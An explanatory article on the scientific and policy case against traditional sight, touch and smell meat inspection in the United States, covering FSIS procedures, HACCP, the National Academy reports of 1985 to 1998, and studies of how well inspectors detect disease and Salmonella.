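# The scientific case against inspecting meat by sight, touch and smell

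## How traditional meat inspection works and the argument against it

Meat inspection is the official examination of animals and their carcasses to decide whether people may eat the meat. In the United States, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), an agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), does this work. Since 1906, federal law has required inspectors to examine every carcass individually, a requirement called carcass-by-carcass inspection. Inspectors have always relied chiefly on sight, touch and smell, a method known as organoleptic inspection.

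From the 1970s, some scientists and officials argued that the method was designed for diseases that had since become rare. Most illness from meat now comes from pathogens (disease-causing microorganisms) such as Salmonella, which inspectors cannot see, feel or smell on a carcass. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, made the most influential version of the argument between 1985 and 1990, and USDA based a regulation on it in 1996.

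### What an inspector does

Inspection starts in the pens, where an inspector watches the cattle, pigs, sheep and goats at rest and in motion and pulls out any that look abnormal. A veterinarian then condemns the animal or lets it go to slaughter under special handling. FSIS explained in *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1995), the proposal that led to the 1996 regulation, that some conditions, such as rabies and heavy-metal poisoning, cause clear signs in a living animal that cannot be seen in its carcass. Chickens and turkeys are too numerous to check individually, so inspectors look at flocks in their crates. This took up less than 1 percent of a poultry inspector's work in the 1980s, according to the National Research Council's *Poultry Inspection* (1987).

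After slaughter, the carcass moves along a line past up to three inspection stations, for the head, the internal organs (the viscera) and the carcass itself. Inspectors in a large plant rotate between the stations, while a single inspector may do everything in a very small one. According to FSIS's *Post-Mortem Livestock Inspection* (2016), inspectors can, for example, see an abscess or a tumor, feel a lump in the tissue or an organ that is firmer than it should be, and smell a burst abscess, a chemical, or the urine odor of uremia, a condition in which failing kidneys leave waste in the blood.

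Cattle inspection goes roughly like this. At the head, the inspector looks over the surfaces and eyes, cuts into the lymph nodes around the jaw and throat, slices the cheek muscles, and looks at and feels the tongue. At the viscera station, the inspector examines the stomachs, esophagus and spleen, cuts the lymph nodes beside the lungs, feels the lungs, and cuts through the wall between the heart's chambers to look inside. The inspector checks the liver especially closely, opening the bile duct to look for flukes (parasitic flatworms) and feeling both sides. At the carcass, the inspector feels certain lymph nodes in the groin and pelvis, then the kidneys and diaphragm, and looks at the cut muscle and bone, the linings of the chest and belly, and the outside. At every station, the inspector also looks for contamination by feces, hair, bile, spilled milk and stomach contents.

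Chickens get a shorter inspection. With one hand, the inspector takes hold of a leg, feels down it for bone disease, opens the body cavity and turns the bird. With the other, the inspector feels the liver and finds the spleen. The National Research Council put the time for all this, including deciding whether to pass the bird, at two to three seconds. Cattle lines are slower, but by 1990 some plants were processing more than 400 head an hour, or one animal every nine seconds, with several inspectors sharing the work on each.

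The inspection can end in three ways. A carcass with nothing wrong passes and receives the federal mark. If a problem is confined to one spot, such as an abscess, the inspector condemns that tissue, a company employee trims it off, and the rest can pass. If disease seems to have spread through the body, or the inspector is unsure, the carcass, head and organs are tagged and a veterinarian decides. Some tagged meat can still reach consumers after a treatment such as cooking or freezing. Condemned meat can't be sold as food. Under the 1906 law, it was stamped as condemned and the plant had to dispose of it in front of an inspector, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

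Inspectors rarely condemn whole carcasses. By its own count, FSIS inspected about 130 million livestock in fiscal year 1993 and condemned 384,543 of them, or 0.3 percent, before or after slaughter. It condemned 0.9 percent of poultry, or nearly 64 million of some 7 billion birds.

Pig inspection has recently become less hands-on. Until July 2026, FSIS inspectors in traditional plants, and company sorters in plants under a newer system, had to cut the lymph nodes under every pig's jaw and feel its organs. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026) ended both requirements, on the grounds that few pigs are condemnable and those that are can be identified by sight. Inspectors may still cut when they think it necessary, as The National Provisioner noted in *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026). Routine inspection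 is now visual only, but every carcass is still inspected.

### The diseases it was designed for

Inspectors cut into lymph nodes and cheeks because of the diseases people feared around 1900. Tuberculosis was common in cattle, and humans could catch it from them. It leaves nodules in the lymph nodes and lungs, which a trained inspector can find by cutting and looking. The larvae of the beef tapeworm form cysts in muscle, and a person who eats them undercooked can end up hosting the adult worm. The cysts are most common in hard-working muscles like those of the jaw and heart, so inspectors slice the cheeks. People also worried about animals that arrived plainly sick, feverish or half-dead, which a seller might be tempted to pass off as sound. In each case the danger to the eater came with a sign in the animal that an inspector could find.

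The German veterinarian Robert von Ostertag wrote the standard textbook on this approach, *Handbuch der Fleischbeschau für Tierärzte, Aerzte und Richter* (Stuttgart, 1892), a handbook of meat inspection "for veterinarians, physicians and judges". The title presumably mentions judges because condemning a carcass destroys its owner's property, and owners went to court. The English translation, *Handbook of meat inspection* (1904), has an introduction by John R. Mohler, a veterinarian in the Bureau of Animal Industry, the USDA bureau that then ran American inspection.

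Federal meat inspection in the United States began with the export trade. European countries started restricting American pork and livestock in the 1880s, partly because they feared trichinosis, a disease caused by a tiny worm in pork. Meatpackers asked Congress for a way to vouch for their products, and Congress passed inspection laws in 1890 and 1891. Inspectors in those years used microscopes as well as their senses, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, but nobody checked whether the packing plants were clean. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described the filth in Chicago's slaughterhouses, and within months Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act.

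The 1906 Act covered cattle, pigs, sheep and goats whose meat would cross state lines or go abroad. It required inspection of the live animals and of every carcass, set sanitary standards for plants, and kept government inspectors in them continuously. The inspectors oversaw nearly 50 million animals in the first year. The Food and Drug Act, passed the same year for almost all other foods, did not require continuous inspection, which is one reason the later dispute was mainly about meat.

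Poultry stayed outside the system for another half century. Chickens were a farm sideline, and buyers usually took home a live or ungutted bird, gutted it themselves and could see whether anything was wrong. They could no longer do this once factories sold birds ready to cook. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 made federal inspection compulsory for poultry sold across state lines and required examination of each carcass after slaughter. According to the National Research Council, Congress acted because marketing patterns had changed, a voluntary federal certificate had helped sales and a national industry wanted uniform rules, not because of a known safety failure. Amendments in 1967 and 1968 extended inspection of an equal standard to meat and poultry sold within a single state.

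### Safety and wholesomeness

Both acts require the inspector to judge together whether the meat could make someone ill and whether it is wholesome. Wholesome meat is free of the disease signs, damage and filth that make meat unacceptable to eat, whether or not they endanger health.

A badly bruised chicken leg is unwholesome. Customers can reasonably object to how it looks, but it won't give anyone food poisoning. A chicken with unblemished skin and Salmonella on it is unsafe, and traditional inspection will pass it. Some defects are both unwholesome and unsafe. A tapeworm cyst is disgusting and infectious, and feces on a carcass are filth that may carry pathogens.

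The law never separated safety from wholesomeness. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 pig rule, sets out that inspectors must condemn meat as "adulterated" if it contains something that may injure health or if it is "unwholesome, or otherwise unfit". The poultry label, "inspected for wholesomeness", also blurred the distinction. FSIS conceded in 1995 that consumers could reasonably take this as a statement about safety, although the agency did not use the two words as synonyms. Some critics wanted to drop the wording as misleading.

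The balance between the two jobs also shifted over the century. As farmers got better at keeping animals healthy, diseased carcasses became rarer and less of a risk to the public. Inspectors still examined every carcass, but they increasingly found defects that put customers off.

### Controlling the process instead

The critics' alternative is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which began in the 1960s as a way of making food safe enough for astronauts. It aims to prevent contamination during production, whereas traditional inspectors look for bad product as it comes down the line. The Institute of Medicine's *Cattle Inspection* (1990), another of the Academy reports, described HACCP in three parts: assess the hazards, determine the points at which to control them, and monitor those points. The version now in general use has seven principles, which are easiest to follow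 on an actual line, such as one that slaughters chickens.

The company starts with a *hazard analysis* (the first principle). It reviews the process from the arrival of the crates to the packing of the birds and lists what could make an eater ill at each stage. Salmonella and Campylobacter from the birds' intestines would be high on the list. Second, it picks the *critical control points*, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Chilling is an obvious one, because cold keeps bacteria from multiplying. Third, it sets a *critical limit* for each point, a measurable value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. For chilling, it could use the federal requirement of the 1980s, under which a four-pound bird had to reach an internal temperature of 40°F (4°C) or below within four hours.

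The fourth principle is *monitoring*. An employee measures the temperature of birds from the chiller with a thermometer at fixed intervals. The fifth is *corrective action*, which the plan sets out in advance. If the birds are too warm, the staff hold them back, find out what went wrong with the chiller, and decide whether to cook the birds or throw them away. The sixth is *verification*. Someone other than the employee who takes the temperatures checks that the thermometer is accurate and that the plan works, for instance by sending samples to a laboratory to test for bacteria. The seventh is *record-keeping*, which lets an outsider reconstruct what happened on a given day.

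Under this system, the government inspector is one of the outsiders who check the company's work. Instead of handling each bird, the inspector reads the records, takes some independent measurements, and confirms that the company did what its plan requires.

### The argument in six steps

Authors differ in how they argue against traditional inspection and in how cautious they are.

1. **The main hazards in meat are now bacteria carried by healthy-looking animals.** Many of the bacteria behind foodborne illness live in the intestines of livestock and poultry without making the animal sick, and reach the meat during slaughter. FSIS estimated in 1995 that meat and poultry contaminated with pathogens might account for nearly 5 million illnesses and more than 4,000 deaths a year.

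2. **The senses cannot detect them.** An inspector can see a smear of feces and have it removed, but the carcass may carry harmful bacteria where it looks clean.

3. **Most of what the senses do detect does not threaten health.** Bruises, tumors and old lesions make up much of an inspector's findings. USDA's inspection agency had come to this view by 1978, when it reported that, with animals so much healthier, little of the carcass examination was necessary to protect the public.

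4. **Process control and testing can reduce the bacteria.** Companies can slaughter more cleanly, treat carcasses with antimicrobial rinses and chill them fast, and laboratory tests can show whether the measures are working.

5. **So the control of hazards should rest on company processes, checked by testing.** The company runs the line and is in a position to prevent contamination, so it should carry the responsibility. The government's part is to set requirements and verify that the company meets them.

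6. **So inspectors' carcass-by-carcass work can shrink.** Company employees can sort out and trim the visible defects, and the government can use fewer inspectors on the line or send them to tasks that bear more directly on health.

The first four steps are factual claims, which microbiologists can test by culturing carcasses and epidemiologists by tracing illnesses to their sources. Each may be true, false, or true only of some animals and some bacteria. Steps 5 and 6 are policy, and they also depend on judgments that laboratory work can't settle, about how far to trust a company's records, who should bear the cost of checking them, and how much the public should pay to keep unwholesome but harmless meat off the shelf. A government could also adopt one of these policies without the other, by requiring companies to control their processes while leaving every inspector in place.

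## What the National Academy committees concluded

Committees of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine, the two advisory bodies of the National Academy of Sciences, reported on food inspection five times between 1985 and 1998. Those that looked at slaughterhouses agreed that inspectors' senses miss the most important bacteria. They were much less sure what should replace the inspectors' work. The committee that studied this question in most detail, in 1987, said it lacked the data to answer it fully.

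### Two reports in 1985

From the late 1970s, FSIS studied and tested several changes to poultry inspection. In 1983, its administrator asked the National Research Council to examine the scientific basis of the whole meat and poultry inspection program. A committee reported its findings in *Meat and Poultry Inspection* (1985).

The committee could not tell whether inspection was working. It found no comprehensive statement of the criteria that justified the procedures, no systematic data on contaminants, and no technically complete analysis of the health benefits, according to the *Executive Summary* of the National Research Council's later poultry report. It decided against recommending one of the newer systems, in which inspectors would no longer examine every bird, and said FSIS should first compare the health risks under the old and new procedures.

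Nobody had shown that inspection protected the public, or that people would be as safe with less of it. The committee in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted change, and the existing system would stay until they met it.

The other 1985 report began with a 1980 request from four federal agencies, including USDA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted to know when it makes sense to set limits on the microbes in a food. A National Research Council subcommittee examined 22 groups of foods. In its *Executive Summary*, the subcommittee said it preferred HACCP to traditional inspection for controlling microbes. One advantage was that an inspector could review a plant's monitoring results and, if they showed that the company had its critical control points under control, spend the time elsewhere.

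The subcommittee's model was canned food, which federal law already required companies to produce in this way. Canned food is an easier case than raw chicken because a canner heats the product enough to kill the dangerous organisms and can check this with a thermometer and a clock. A slaughterhouse that sells raw meat has no equivalent step.

The subcommittee could not establish a need for legal limits on pathogens in raw meat and poultry. It attributed the vast majority of foodborne disease to mishandling in homes and in places that serve food, and it wanted more education for food handlers and more inspection of restaurants and canteens. This makes it harder to cite the Academy in support of replacing visual inspection with a Salmonella standard. The subcommittee supported process control, but it saw microbial testing mostly as one possible way to monitor it, and noted that physical tests,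 chemical tests and visual checks were more common.

### The 1987 study of chickens

FSIS responded to the call for a risk analysis by paying for a second study, limited to broilers, the young chickens raised for meat. The National Research Council appointed seven people under Joseph Rodricks of the Environ Corporation, including a member of the Centers for Disease Control's bacterial diseases division, a veterinary professor and a decision analyst. They met five times, visited two plants, and took testimony or written material from federal veterinarians, the chicken industry, a consumer group and the inspectors' union, according to the preface of *The Basis for a Risk-Assessment Approach* (1987).

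FSIS had given the committee three tasks: build a model of how chicken makes people ill, use it to evaluate inspection, and assess whether inspectors should examine samples of birds. The committee asked whether the existing system's techniques were "reasonably related" to the level of risk.

The model follows the bird through five stages: the farm, slaughter, packing and processing, distribution and preparation, and the meal. The analyst lists the points at which a hazard can enter, grow or shrink, then asks how much a given control affects each point and, as a result, the number of people who fall ill.

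A chick can catch Salmonella through the egg, in the hatchery or from its feed. In the plant, the machines that pull off the feathers have rubber fingers that are hard to clean. If the gut tears when a machine removes it, the contents spill over the carcass. Thousands of birds may then share a bath of iced water, and later a cook may carry the bacteria from the raw chicken to a salad. The inspector stands at one point on this route. The committee noted in *Application of the Model to the Current FSIS Inspection System* that the inspector had between 1 and 1.5 seconds for each bird in the faster systems FSIS was introducing.

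The committee concluded that inspection gave "little opportunity to detect or control the most significant health risks" of chicken. But it said it did not have enough information to conclude that inspection had no health benefits. Inspectors might prevent some illness, for instance by removing a bird with an infection that has spread through its body, but nobody had measured how much. The committee also saw some use in the inspectors' separate check each morning that equipment is visibly clean before work starts.

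The committee wanted FSIS to keep putting substantial resources into the slaughterhouse, but to redirect them toward things more likely to protect health, such as cleaner plucking machines and better control of the chillers. It thought the slaughter stage was more important because FSIS had no authority on the farm, where many of the bacteria come from. It also wanted raw chicken labeled with handling instructions, although it did not think consumers should bear sole responsibility for the bacteria.

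### What rested on data and what on judgment

A full quantitative risk assessment would estimate the number of illnesses under each inspection system. The chapter *Risk-Assessment Model for Poultry Inspection* reports that this was impossible because of "a lack of data and limited resources". The committee instead relied on qualitative reasoning and expert judgment, using essentially the same data as the 1985 committee, which had been unable to reach a conclusion.

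The committee had good data for some of its conclusions. The evidence was conclusive that birds carry Salmonella and Campylobacter both at slaughter and in shops. Researchers surveyed the same 15 federally inspected plants twice and found Salmonella on 28.6 percent of chickens in 1967 and 36.9 percent in 1979. A further survey in 1982–84, after lines had sped up, found it on 35 percent. The committee used these figures mainly to argue that faster lines had not made contamination more common, though it wanted more studies before anyone called line speed irrelevant. Inspectors examined every carcass in these plants, yet about a third of the birds surveyed still carried Salmonella. The surveys can't show how many would have carried it without inspection, because they included no uninspected birds for comparison.

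The evidence on illness was less complete. Epidemiological studies attributed about 48 percent of Campylobacter infections to chicken, but for Salmonella the committee said only that chicken was "probably an important source". It estimated that each of the two bacteria caused up to 2,000 cases per 100,000 people a year, from all foods and other sources. In a country of about 240 million, that would be up to 4.8 million cases each. Elsewhere in the same report, the committee put salmonellosis at as many as 2 million cases a year. Both figures are upper estimates, so they do not strictly conflict, but the gap between them suggests how uncertain the size of the problem was.

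The committee also did not know how the bacteria on a carcass relate to illness in the person who eats it. Carcasses can pick up more bacteria after they leave the plant, and thorough cooking kills the bacteria. Partly for this reason, the committee called it premature to set formal limits for accepting or rejecting raw chicken. Its position was similar to that of the 1985 subcommittee.

A change of policy would depend on the claim that another system would protect people better. The 1987 committee had no trial and no estimate of illnesses avoided to support that claim, and it suitably said only that the alternatives "may provide greater benefits". In its *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the committee warned that qualitative reasoning is often too vague and error-prone to support definitive decisions about human health. That warning applies to its own work too, though more to some parts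 than others. Qualitative reasoning is enough to establish that an inspector can't see Salmonella, but whether fewer people would fall ill if inspectors looked at one bird in 500 is a quantitative question, and the committee had only a qualitative answer. The 1985 committee had asked for a comparison of the old and new systems before any change. The 1987 committee designed a method for that comparison but did not have the data to carry it out.

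This may explain why its advice on timing varied. In the chapter evaluating the system, the committee urged FSIS to "strongly consider immediate changes" in its inspection practices, but in the recommendations it asked the agency to begin preparing for a shift.

### Spending in proportion to risk

The committee's most general principle was that, because the government pays for inspection to protect public health, it should spend the funds "in direct proportion to the magnitude of the public health risks". Few of the problems inspectors found threatened anyone's health, so most of their effort was misdirected.

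The committee stated the principle in two ways that can lead to different budgets. One was to spend in direct proportion to risk. The other, in the chapter on the risk model, was that inspection should reduce illness and death as much as possible for a given expenditure, which depends on how much spending shrinks each risk as well as on how large the risk is. The committee thought proper preparation could prevent almost all food poisoning from bacteria on poultry, for example, so the risk from careless cooking is large, and a budget proportional to risk would send a lot of money there. To reduce illness the most, FSIS would first ask whether labels and leaflets change how people cook, and might find that cleaning the plucking machines does more good per dollar. This second approach is more defensible, but it needs evidence on what each measure achieves, which FSIS lacked.

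The committee argued that an agency choosing among inspection strategies needs to know only which risks are larger than others, not their absolute size. Such a ranking is enough to put Salmonella ahead of bruises, but not to decide how many inspectors should move from one to the other.

The principle also rests on the assumption that protecting health is the only purpose of public spending on inspection. The law also requires inspectors to remove unwholesome meat, and people may be willing to pay taxes for that. The committee saw "no justification" for the government's intense involvement if the only benefits were aesthetic. This is a judgment about what the public should pay for, which risk assessment cannot settle. The committee had placed such decisions outside its remit when it called risk management "a political rather than scientific task" in the chapter on the model.

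### Sampling birds instead of inspecting each one

The committee instead proposed a quality assurance program centered on random sampling. Inspectors would examine far fewer birds, but much more thoroughly, and the results would show how well the plant was controlling its process.

In the first stage, a random number generator connected to the line would flag between 1 bird in 500 and 1 in 5,000, depending on the plant's and grower's records. Inspection staff could influence how many birds were flagged but not which ones. Workers would mark the flagged birds with their flock and time and hang them on a rack, where an inspector would examine them by sight, touch and smell in much more detail than on the line.

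In the second stage, most of these birds would go back on the line, and staff would keep a random 1 in 20 to 1 in 500 for simple laboratory tests at the plant, covering bacteria and chemical residues. In the third stage, staff would freeze or otherwise preserve a further random subsample and send it to a central laboratory for tests, mostly chemical, that a plant cannot do. The committee gave no fraction for this stage.

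The table applies the committee's fractions to a plant that kills 100,000 birds a day, somewhat more than the 60,000 to 70,000 the committee had in mind for a large plant. The share of tested birds that go on to the central laboratory, 1 in 10, is an assumption made for illustration.

| Stage | At the highest rates | At the lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detailed examination | 1 in 500: 200 birds a day | 1 in 5,000: 20 birds a day |
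| 2. Tests at the plant | 1 in 20 of those: 10 birds a day | 1 in 500 of those: 1 bird every 25 working days |
| 3. Central laboratory | 1 in 10 of those: 1 bird a day | 1 in 10 of those: 1 bird every 250 working days |

At the high rates, inspectors could look at each bird properly. Inspecting 100,000 birds a day at two seconds each takes about 56 hours of inspectors' time. The same hours would allow almost 17 minutes for each of 200 birds.

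How much the plant and the government would learn depends heavily on the fraction of birds sampled. Suppose a disease visible on close examination affects 1 percent of the day's birds. A random sample of 200 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has about an 18 percent chance. Now suppose 35 percent of the birds carry Salmonella, as in the 1982–84 survey, and the laboratory tests 10 a day. Between one and six positives would be unremarkable on any day, so the plant could not tell a good day from a bad one by a single day's result. After a month, with some 220 birds tested, the plant would know its Salmonella rate to within about 6 percentage points either way. At the lowest testing rates, it would test about 10 birds a year, too few to show much. The real uncertainty would be greater, because these calculations treat each bird as an independent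 draw and birds from one flock tend to share infections.

The committee had criticized FSIS's sampling for chemical residues as potentially misleading. The agency tested about 300 chickens a year nationwide. If 1 percent of all birds are contaminated, a sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But 1 percent of more than 4 billion birds is over 40 million, and the calculation assumes that the contamination is spread evenly. The tests could easily miss an accident at one farm, and the committee pointed out that some plants might go for years without a test. It preferred to sample by flock, or by some other group of birds with a common origin.

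This sampling was meant to gather information and correct the process. It would not remove contaminated chickens from sale, except perhaps through a recall when a problem was very serious, because plants ship fresh birds within days and some results would arrive after the birds had gone. The committee hoped faster tests would eventually allow plants to hold back contaminated birds.

Random sampling would not remove most visibly diseased birds either. At a condemnation rate of about 0.9 percent, inspectors at the plant in the example now remove around 900 birds a day. A random sample of 200 would include about two of them. Unless inspectors kept examining the line, company employees would have to find the rest.

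### Why the committee kept some inspection by the senses

The committee said that inspection by sight, touch and smell had no demonstrated health value, but it recommended that inspectors keep using it on the sampled birds. It acknowledged that this looked inconsistent but denied that it was, because the inspectors would not be trying to catch individual bad birds. The government would use the findings to learn how companies were responding to the new system, whether their own inspection was getting worse, and whether a flock or a machine had developed a problem that might affect health. The committee also wanted the sampling to press companies to maintain their inspection standards and to help FSIS meet its legal mandate.

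The committee called its sample of one bird in 500 "a minimum for FSIS involvement, not a maximum". Under the plan, the inspector in charge could add any other inspection, including the kind already in use. For a suspect flock, such as one in which many birds had septicemia (a blood infection), FSIS could raise the fraction to as much as 100 percent. The committee thought that plants with strong quality control and a long clean record might one day do without the first stage, but it did not recommend dropping it under existing conditions.

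All this is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the government's role open. A minimum of 20 birds a day is very little, and any further inspection would depend on the inspector in charge and on FSIS's budget. The committee also did not explain how a sample would satisfy a law that requires inspection of every carcass. Its discussion of risk assessment deliberately set legal constraints aside, which was sensible for a scientific exercise. But Congress would probably have to act before FSIS could replace the existing inspection with the plan.

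### Streamlined inspection for cattle

In 1990 an Institute of Medicine committee evaluated the Streamlined Inspection System for Cattle (SIS-C), which USDA had been testing at five plants. The system gave company employees some of the inspectors' tasks, on the theory that industry should be responsible for the quality of the meat while the government concentrated on safety.

It seemed best suited to large plants that slaughter young steers and heifers from feedlots. These cattle are similar in age and size and less likely to be sick than old dairy cows, so inspectors find few visible defects in them. The Institute of Medicine committee also noted that about 10 percent of the plants handled 90 percent of commercial cattle, and FSIS lacked the resources to keep adding inspectors as volumes grew.

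According to the Los Angeles Times article *Call for Revamping Beef Inspection*, the committee said that USDA should adopt the system with modifications, and that beef inspection needed fundamental reform because foodborne disease was increasing. The committee had reservations about whether FSIS was ready for that reform, writing that the agency had committed itself to HACCP in 1989 "without any clear evidence" that all its personnel fully understood it.

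The committee interviewed 24 FSIS inspectors and received sworn affidavits signed by more than 50. Some supported the streamlined system, but many opposed it and thought that they had lost control of the slaughter line and that extending the system nationwide would seriously endanger the public. The committee summarized their testimony in an appendix, *Summary of Verbal and Written Testimony by FSIS Inspectors*.

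Several objections were about what inspectors could no longer see or feel. They had stopped feeling tongues, hearts, diaphragms and esophagi. Workers did not split the carcass until it had passed every inspection station, so government inspectors saw the inside only if the carcass was in the random sample. Inspectors wanted a colleague at a final checkpoint just before the wash. They also thought the wash spread bacteria and hid fecal stains.

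Other objections were about the companies. Company quality control staff did part of the monitoring, and some of them were in profit-sharing schemes. Inspectors alleged that managers pressed them to sacrifice cleanliness to speed up the line. The workers who trimmed dirty carcasses had little training, left quickly, and often knew too little English to follow the training. The visible-defect score that required a company to rework its carcasses was too lenient. When an inspector and a company disagreed, FSIS frequently sided with the company.

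The committee took the inspectors' complaints seriously but did not accept all of them. It could not investigate the specific incidents, it thought many of the complaints applied equally to traditional inspection, and it noticed the attitude of disgruntled employees. When inspectors complained that many lots of cattle were never sampled, it suggested that they might have misunderstood sampling, which monitors a process and does not screen out bad meat. Still, it believed that they were sincere, and it found it "disheartening" that the system's severest critics were the agency's own staff.

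The inspectors had an interest in the outcome, since the system threatened their jobs and authority, and nobody had verified their accounts. But most of what they said about the companies can't be dismissed on microbiological grounds. If an inspector can't feel Salmonella on a tongue, no longer feeling tongues may matter little for that hazard. A company employee who lets dirty carcasses through because a bonus depends on speed is a problem under any theory of how meat makes people ill, and a bigger one in a system that relies on the company's own monitoring. Sampling can monitor a process without checking every lot, but someone has to act on the results, and the inspectors complained that the threshold for action was too high and that the agency didn't back them.

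The dispute continued after the report. By 1992 the system covered a fifth of the nation's beef supply, according to the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that called for eliminating it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that David Carney, an inspector and union official who had visited two of the plants with a USDA review team, called the system an illegal and substantial danger to public health.

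### The 1998 report

Congress requested the last report in the series, *Ensuring Safe Food* (1998), from a joint committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council. It covered the whole federal food safety system, including slaughter inspection. The committee wanted one official in charge of food safety and a change in the law so that agencies could direct inspection according to scientific assessments of risk. For meat and poultry, this meant replacing the required continuous inspection with methods that could detect the hazards of concern. The 1985 committee had refused to recommend moving away from continuous inspection until FSIS had compared the risks.

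## What sight, touch and smell can and cannot detect

Inspectors cannot detect Salmonella on a carcass, as all the Academy committees that looked at slaughterhouses accepted. In field studies, they also missed many cases of diseases they can see, including about half or more of the cattle with tuberculosis, which the procedures were designed to find.

### Why nobody can see or smell the bacteria

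A Salmonella cell is two or three thousandths of a millimeter long, and anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimeter is hard to see with the naked eye. A thousand cells packed side by side would cover a square about a twentieth of a millimeter across, still too small to see. On a chicken, they would be scattered over the whole skin, at about one cell per square centimeter.

The number of bacteria needed to make someone ill depends on the strain, the food and the person. In some outbreaks, people fell ill after eating well under a thousand Salmonella cells, and fewer than a hundred cells of E. coli O157:H7 can cause an infection. Smaller numbers also matter, because the bacteria multiply if someone leaves the meat in a warm kitchen.

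Smell doesn't help inspectors find dangerous bacteria either. Bad meat smells because bacteria release chemicals as they break it down, and the smell usually becomes noticeable at around ten million bacteria per square centimeter. Most of those bacteria grow well in a refrigerator and seldom make anyone ill, whereas Salmonella barely grows in the cold. Meat can therefore smell fresh and still carry Salmonella. Inspectors also examine the carcass soon after slaughter, before the spoilage bacteria have had time to grow.

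Inspectors can see feces, but whether a clean-looking carcass has fewer bacteria on it is a separate question.

### Healthy carriers

Inspectors look for the damage that germs do and for the body's reaction to them, not for the germs themselves. The nodules of tuberculosis, for example, form when a cow's immune system walls off the bacteria. A healthy carrier, an animal that harbors a pathogen without becoming ill, looks normal in the pen, and so do its organs after slaughter. Campylobacter usually lives in a chicken's gut without provoking anything an inspector could notice. E. coli O157:H7 makes a toxin that damages human blood vessels, but the blood vessels of cattle lack the molecule that the toxin attaches to, so the cattle stay well.

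Jackman and Hathaway (2006), in *Lamb Carcass Examination in New Zealand*, attributed the risk to human health "almost entirely" to animals carrying Salmonella, Campylobacter and E. coli O157:H7 without symptoms. They were proposing that examiners stop feeling lamb carcasses, and they referred to scientific studies without naming them, so their claim is better read as the position of New Zealand's food safety regulator than as evidence.

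In *Risk assessment of organoleptic postmortem inspection procedures for pigs*, Pointon, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) followed the inspection of 36,059 pigs at three Australian slaughterhouses over 12 months. They recorded visible abnormalities that might matter for foodborne disease, then had a laboratory test some of the abnormal tissue and some tissue that inspectors had classed as normal. For a given number of carcasses, contaminated lymph nodes that looked normal were commonly 100 times as frequent as those that looked abnormal. The laboratory found no hazards in two types of abnormal node.

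Nearly all lymph nodes look normal, so this does not mean that a normal node is 100 times as dangerous as a swollen one. If 1 percent looked abnormal and both kinds were equally likely to carry bacteria, contaminated normal nodes would still outnumber contaminated abnormal ones by 99 to 1. But people who eat pork are exposed to the total, and Pointon and colleagues concluded that removing the visible abnormalities was unlikely to reduce that exposure by much. They noted that processing and cooking could change this conclusion. Hill, Brouwer and colleagues (2013), in *A risk and benefit assessment for visual-only meat inspection*, also judged inspection of British pigs ineffective at identifying Salmonella and Campylobacter.

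Some illness from meat doesn't start in the animal. *Lessons Learned and Outcomes from Risk-Based Modernisation of Post-Mortem Inspection* (Pointon, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2024) described Staphylococcus aureus as a common cause of meat-borne illness in Australia. Outbreaks began when people contaminated cooked meat with their own bacteria and the meat was then kept too warm. No slaughterhouse control, whether run by an inspector or the company, would prevent these cases.

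### How much Salmonella leaves with the condemned birds

Inspectors might still remove some Salmonella by accident, if the birds they condemn for other reasons carry it. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant slaughters 10,000 birds, 2,000 of them carry Salmonella, and inspectors condemn 50 for visible disease.

If condemned birds carry Salmonella at the same rate as the rest, 20 percent of the 50 carry it, and inspection removes 10 of the 2,000 carriers, or 0.5 percent. Sick birds may well be more likely to carry it, but even if all 50 do, inspection removes 2.5 percent of the carriers. Between 1,950 and 1,990 contaminated birds reach the shops, and about 20 percent of the birds on sale still carry Salmonella.

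However skilled the inspectors are, condemning 50 birds can remove at most 50 carriers. To remove half of the carriers, they would have to condemn at least 1,000 birds, even if every one were a carrier. At the 1993 poultry condemnation rate of 0.9 percent, inspectors in this plant would condemn 90 birds and remove between 18 and 90 carriers.

The example counts birds, not bacteria. A very sick bird could carry far more Salmonella than a healthy carrier and contaminate its neighbors in the chiller, so these percentages might somewhat understate the benefit of condemning it. The example also omits any benefit from inspectors having feces trimmed off. But including both effects would probably not raise 2.5 percent enough to count as controlling Salmonella.

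### How often inspectors find visible disease

Sensitivity is the share of affected carcasses that an inspection detects. If 100 carcasses have abscesses and inspectors find 80 of them, the sensitivity for abscesses is 80 percent. Specificity is the share of unaffected carcasses that inspectors pass. The difficult part of measuring either is finding out which carcasses are really affected.

*Quantitative risk assessment and cost-effectiveness* (Hathaway and McKenzie, 1987) used a New Zealand trial of two ways to inspect adult sheep for liver fluke. New Zealand inspectors looked at the liver and felt it, while European rules required a cut into the surface that faces the stomach. Slicing up each liver afterwards showed that 506 of 9,322 were infected.

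| | Looking and feeling | Cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Infected livers found | 457 | 480 |
| Infected livers missed | 49 | 26 |
| Sound livers wrongly rejected | 40 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Infected livers missed per 1,000 sheep | 5.3 | 2.8 |

The two methods rejected similar numbers of livers, 497 and 480, but one missed nearly twice as many infected livers as the other. False alarms kept the totals close, so anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the methods equally good. Regulators had been comparing inspection methods in this way, and Hathaway and McKenzie called such comparisons scientifically invalid.

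They used the trial in a model for judging any inspection procedure after slaughter. The analyst identifies the hazard, describes how much harm it does, estimates how many consumers would be exposed to it under each procedure, and combines these into a level of risk. The number exposed depends on how common the condition is and how often inspectors miss it. Here 5.4 percent of sheep had fluke, and inspection by sight and touch missed 9.7 percent of those, which gives the 5.3 per 1,000 in the table.

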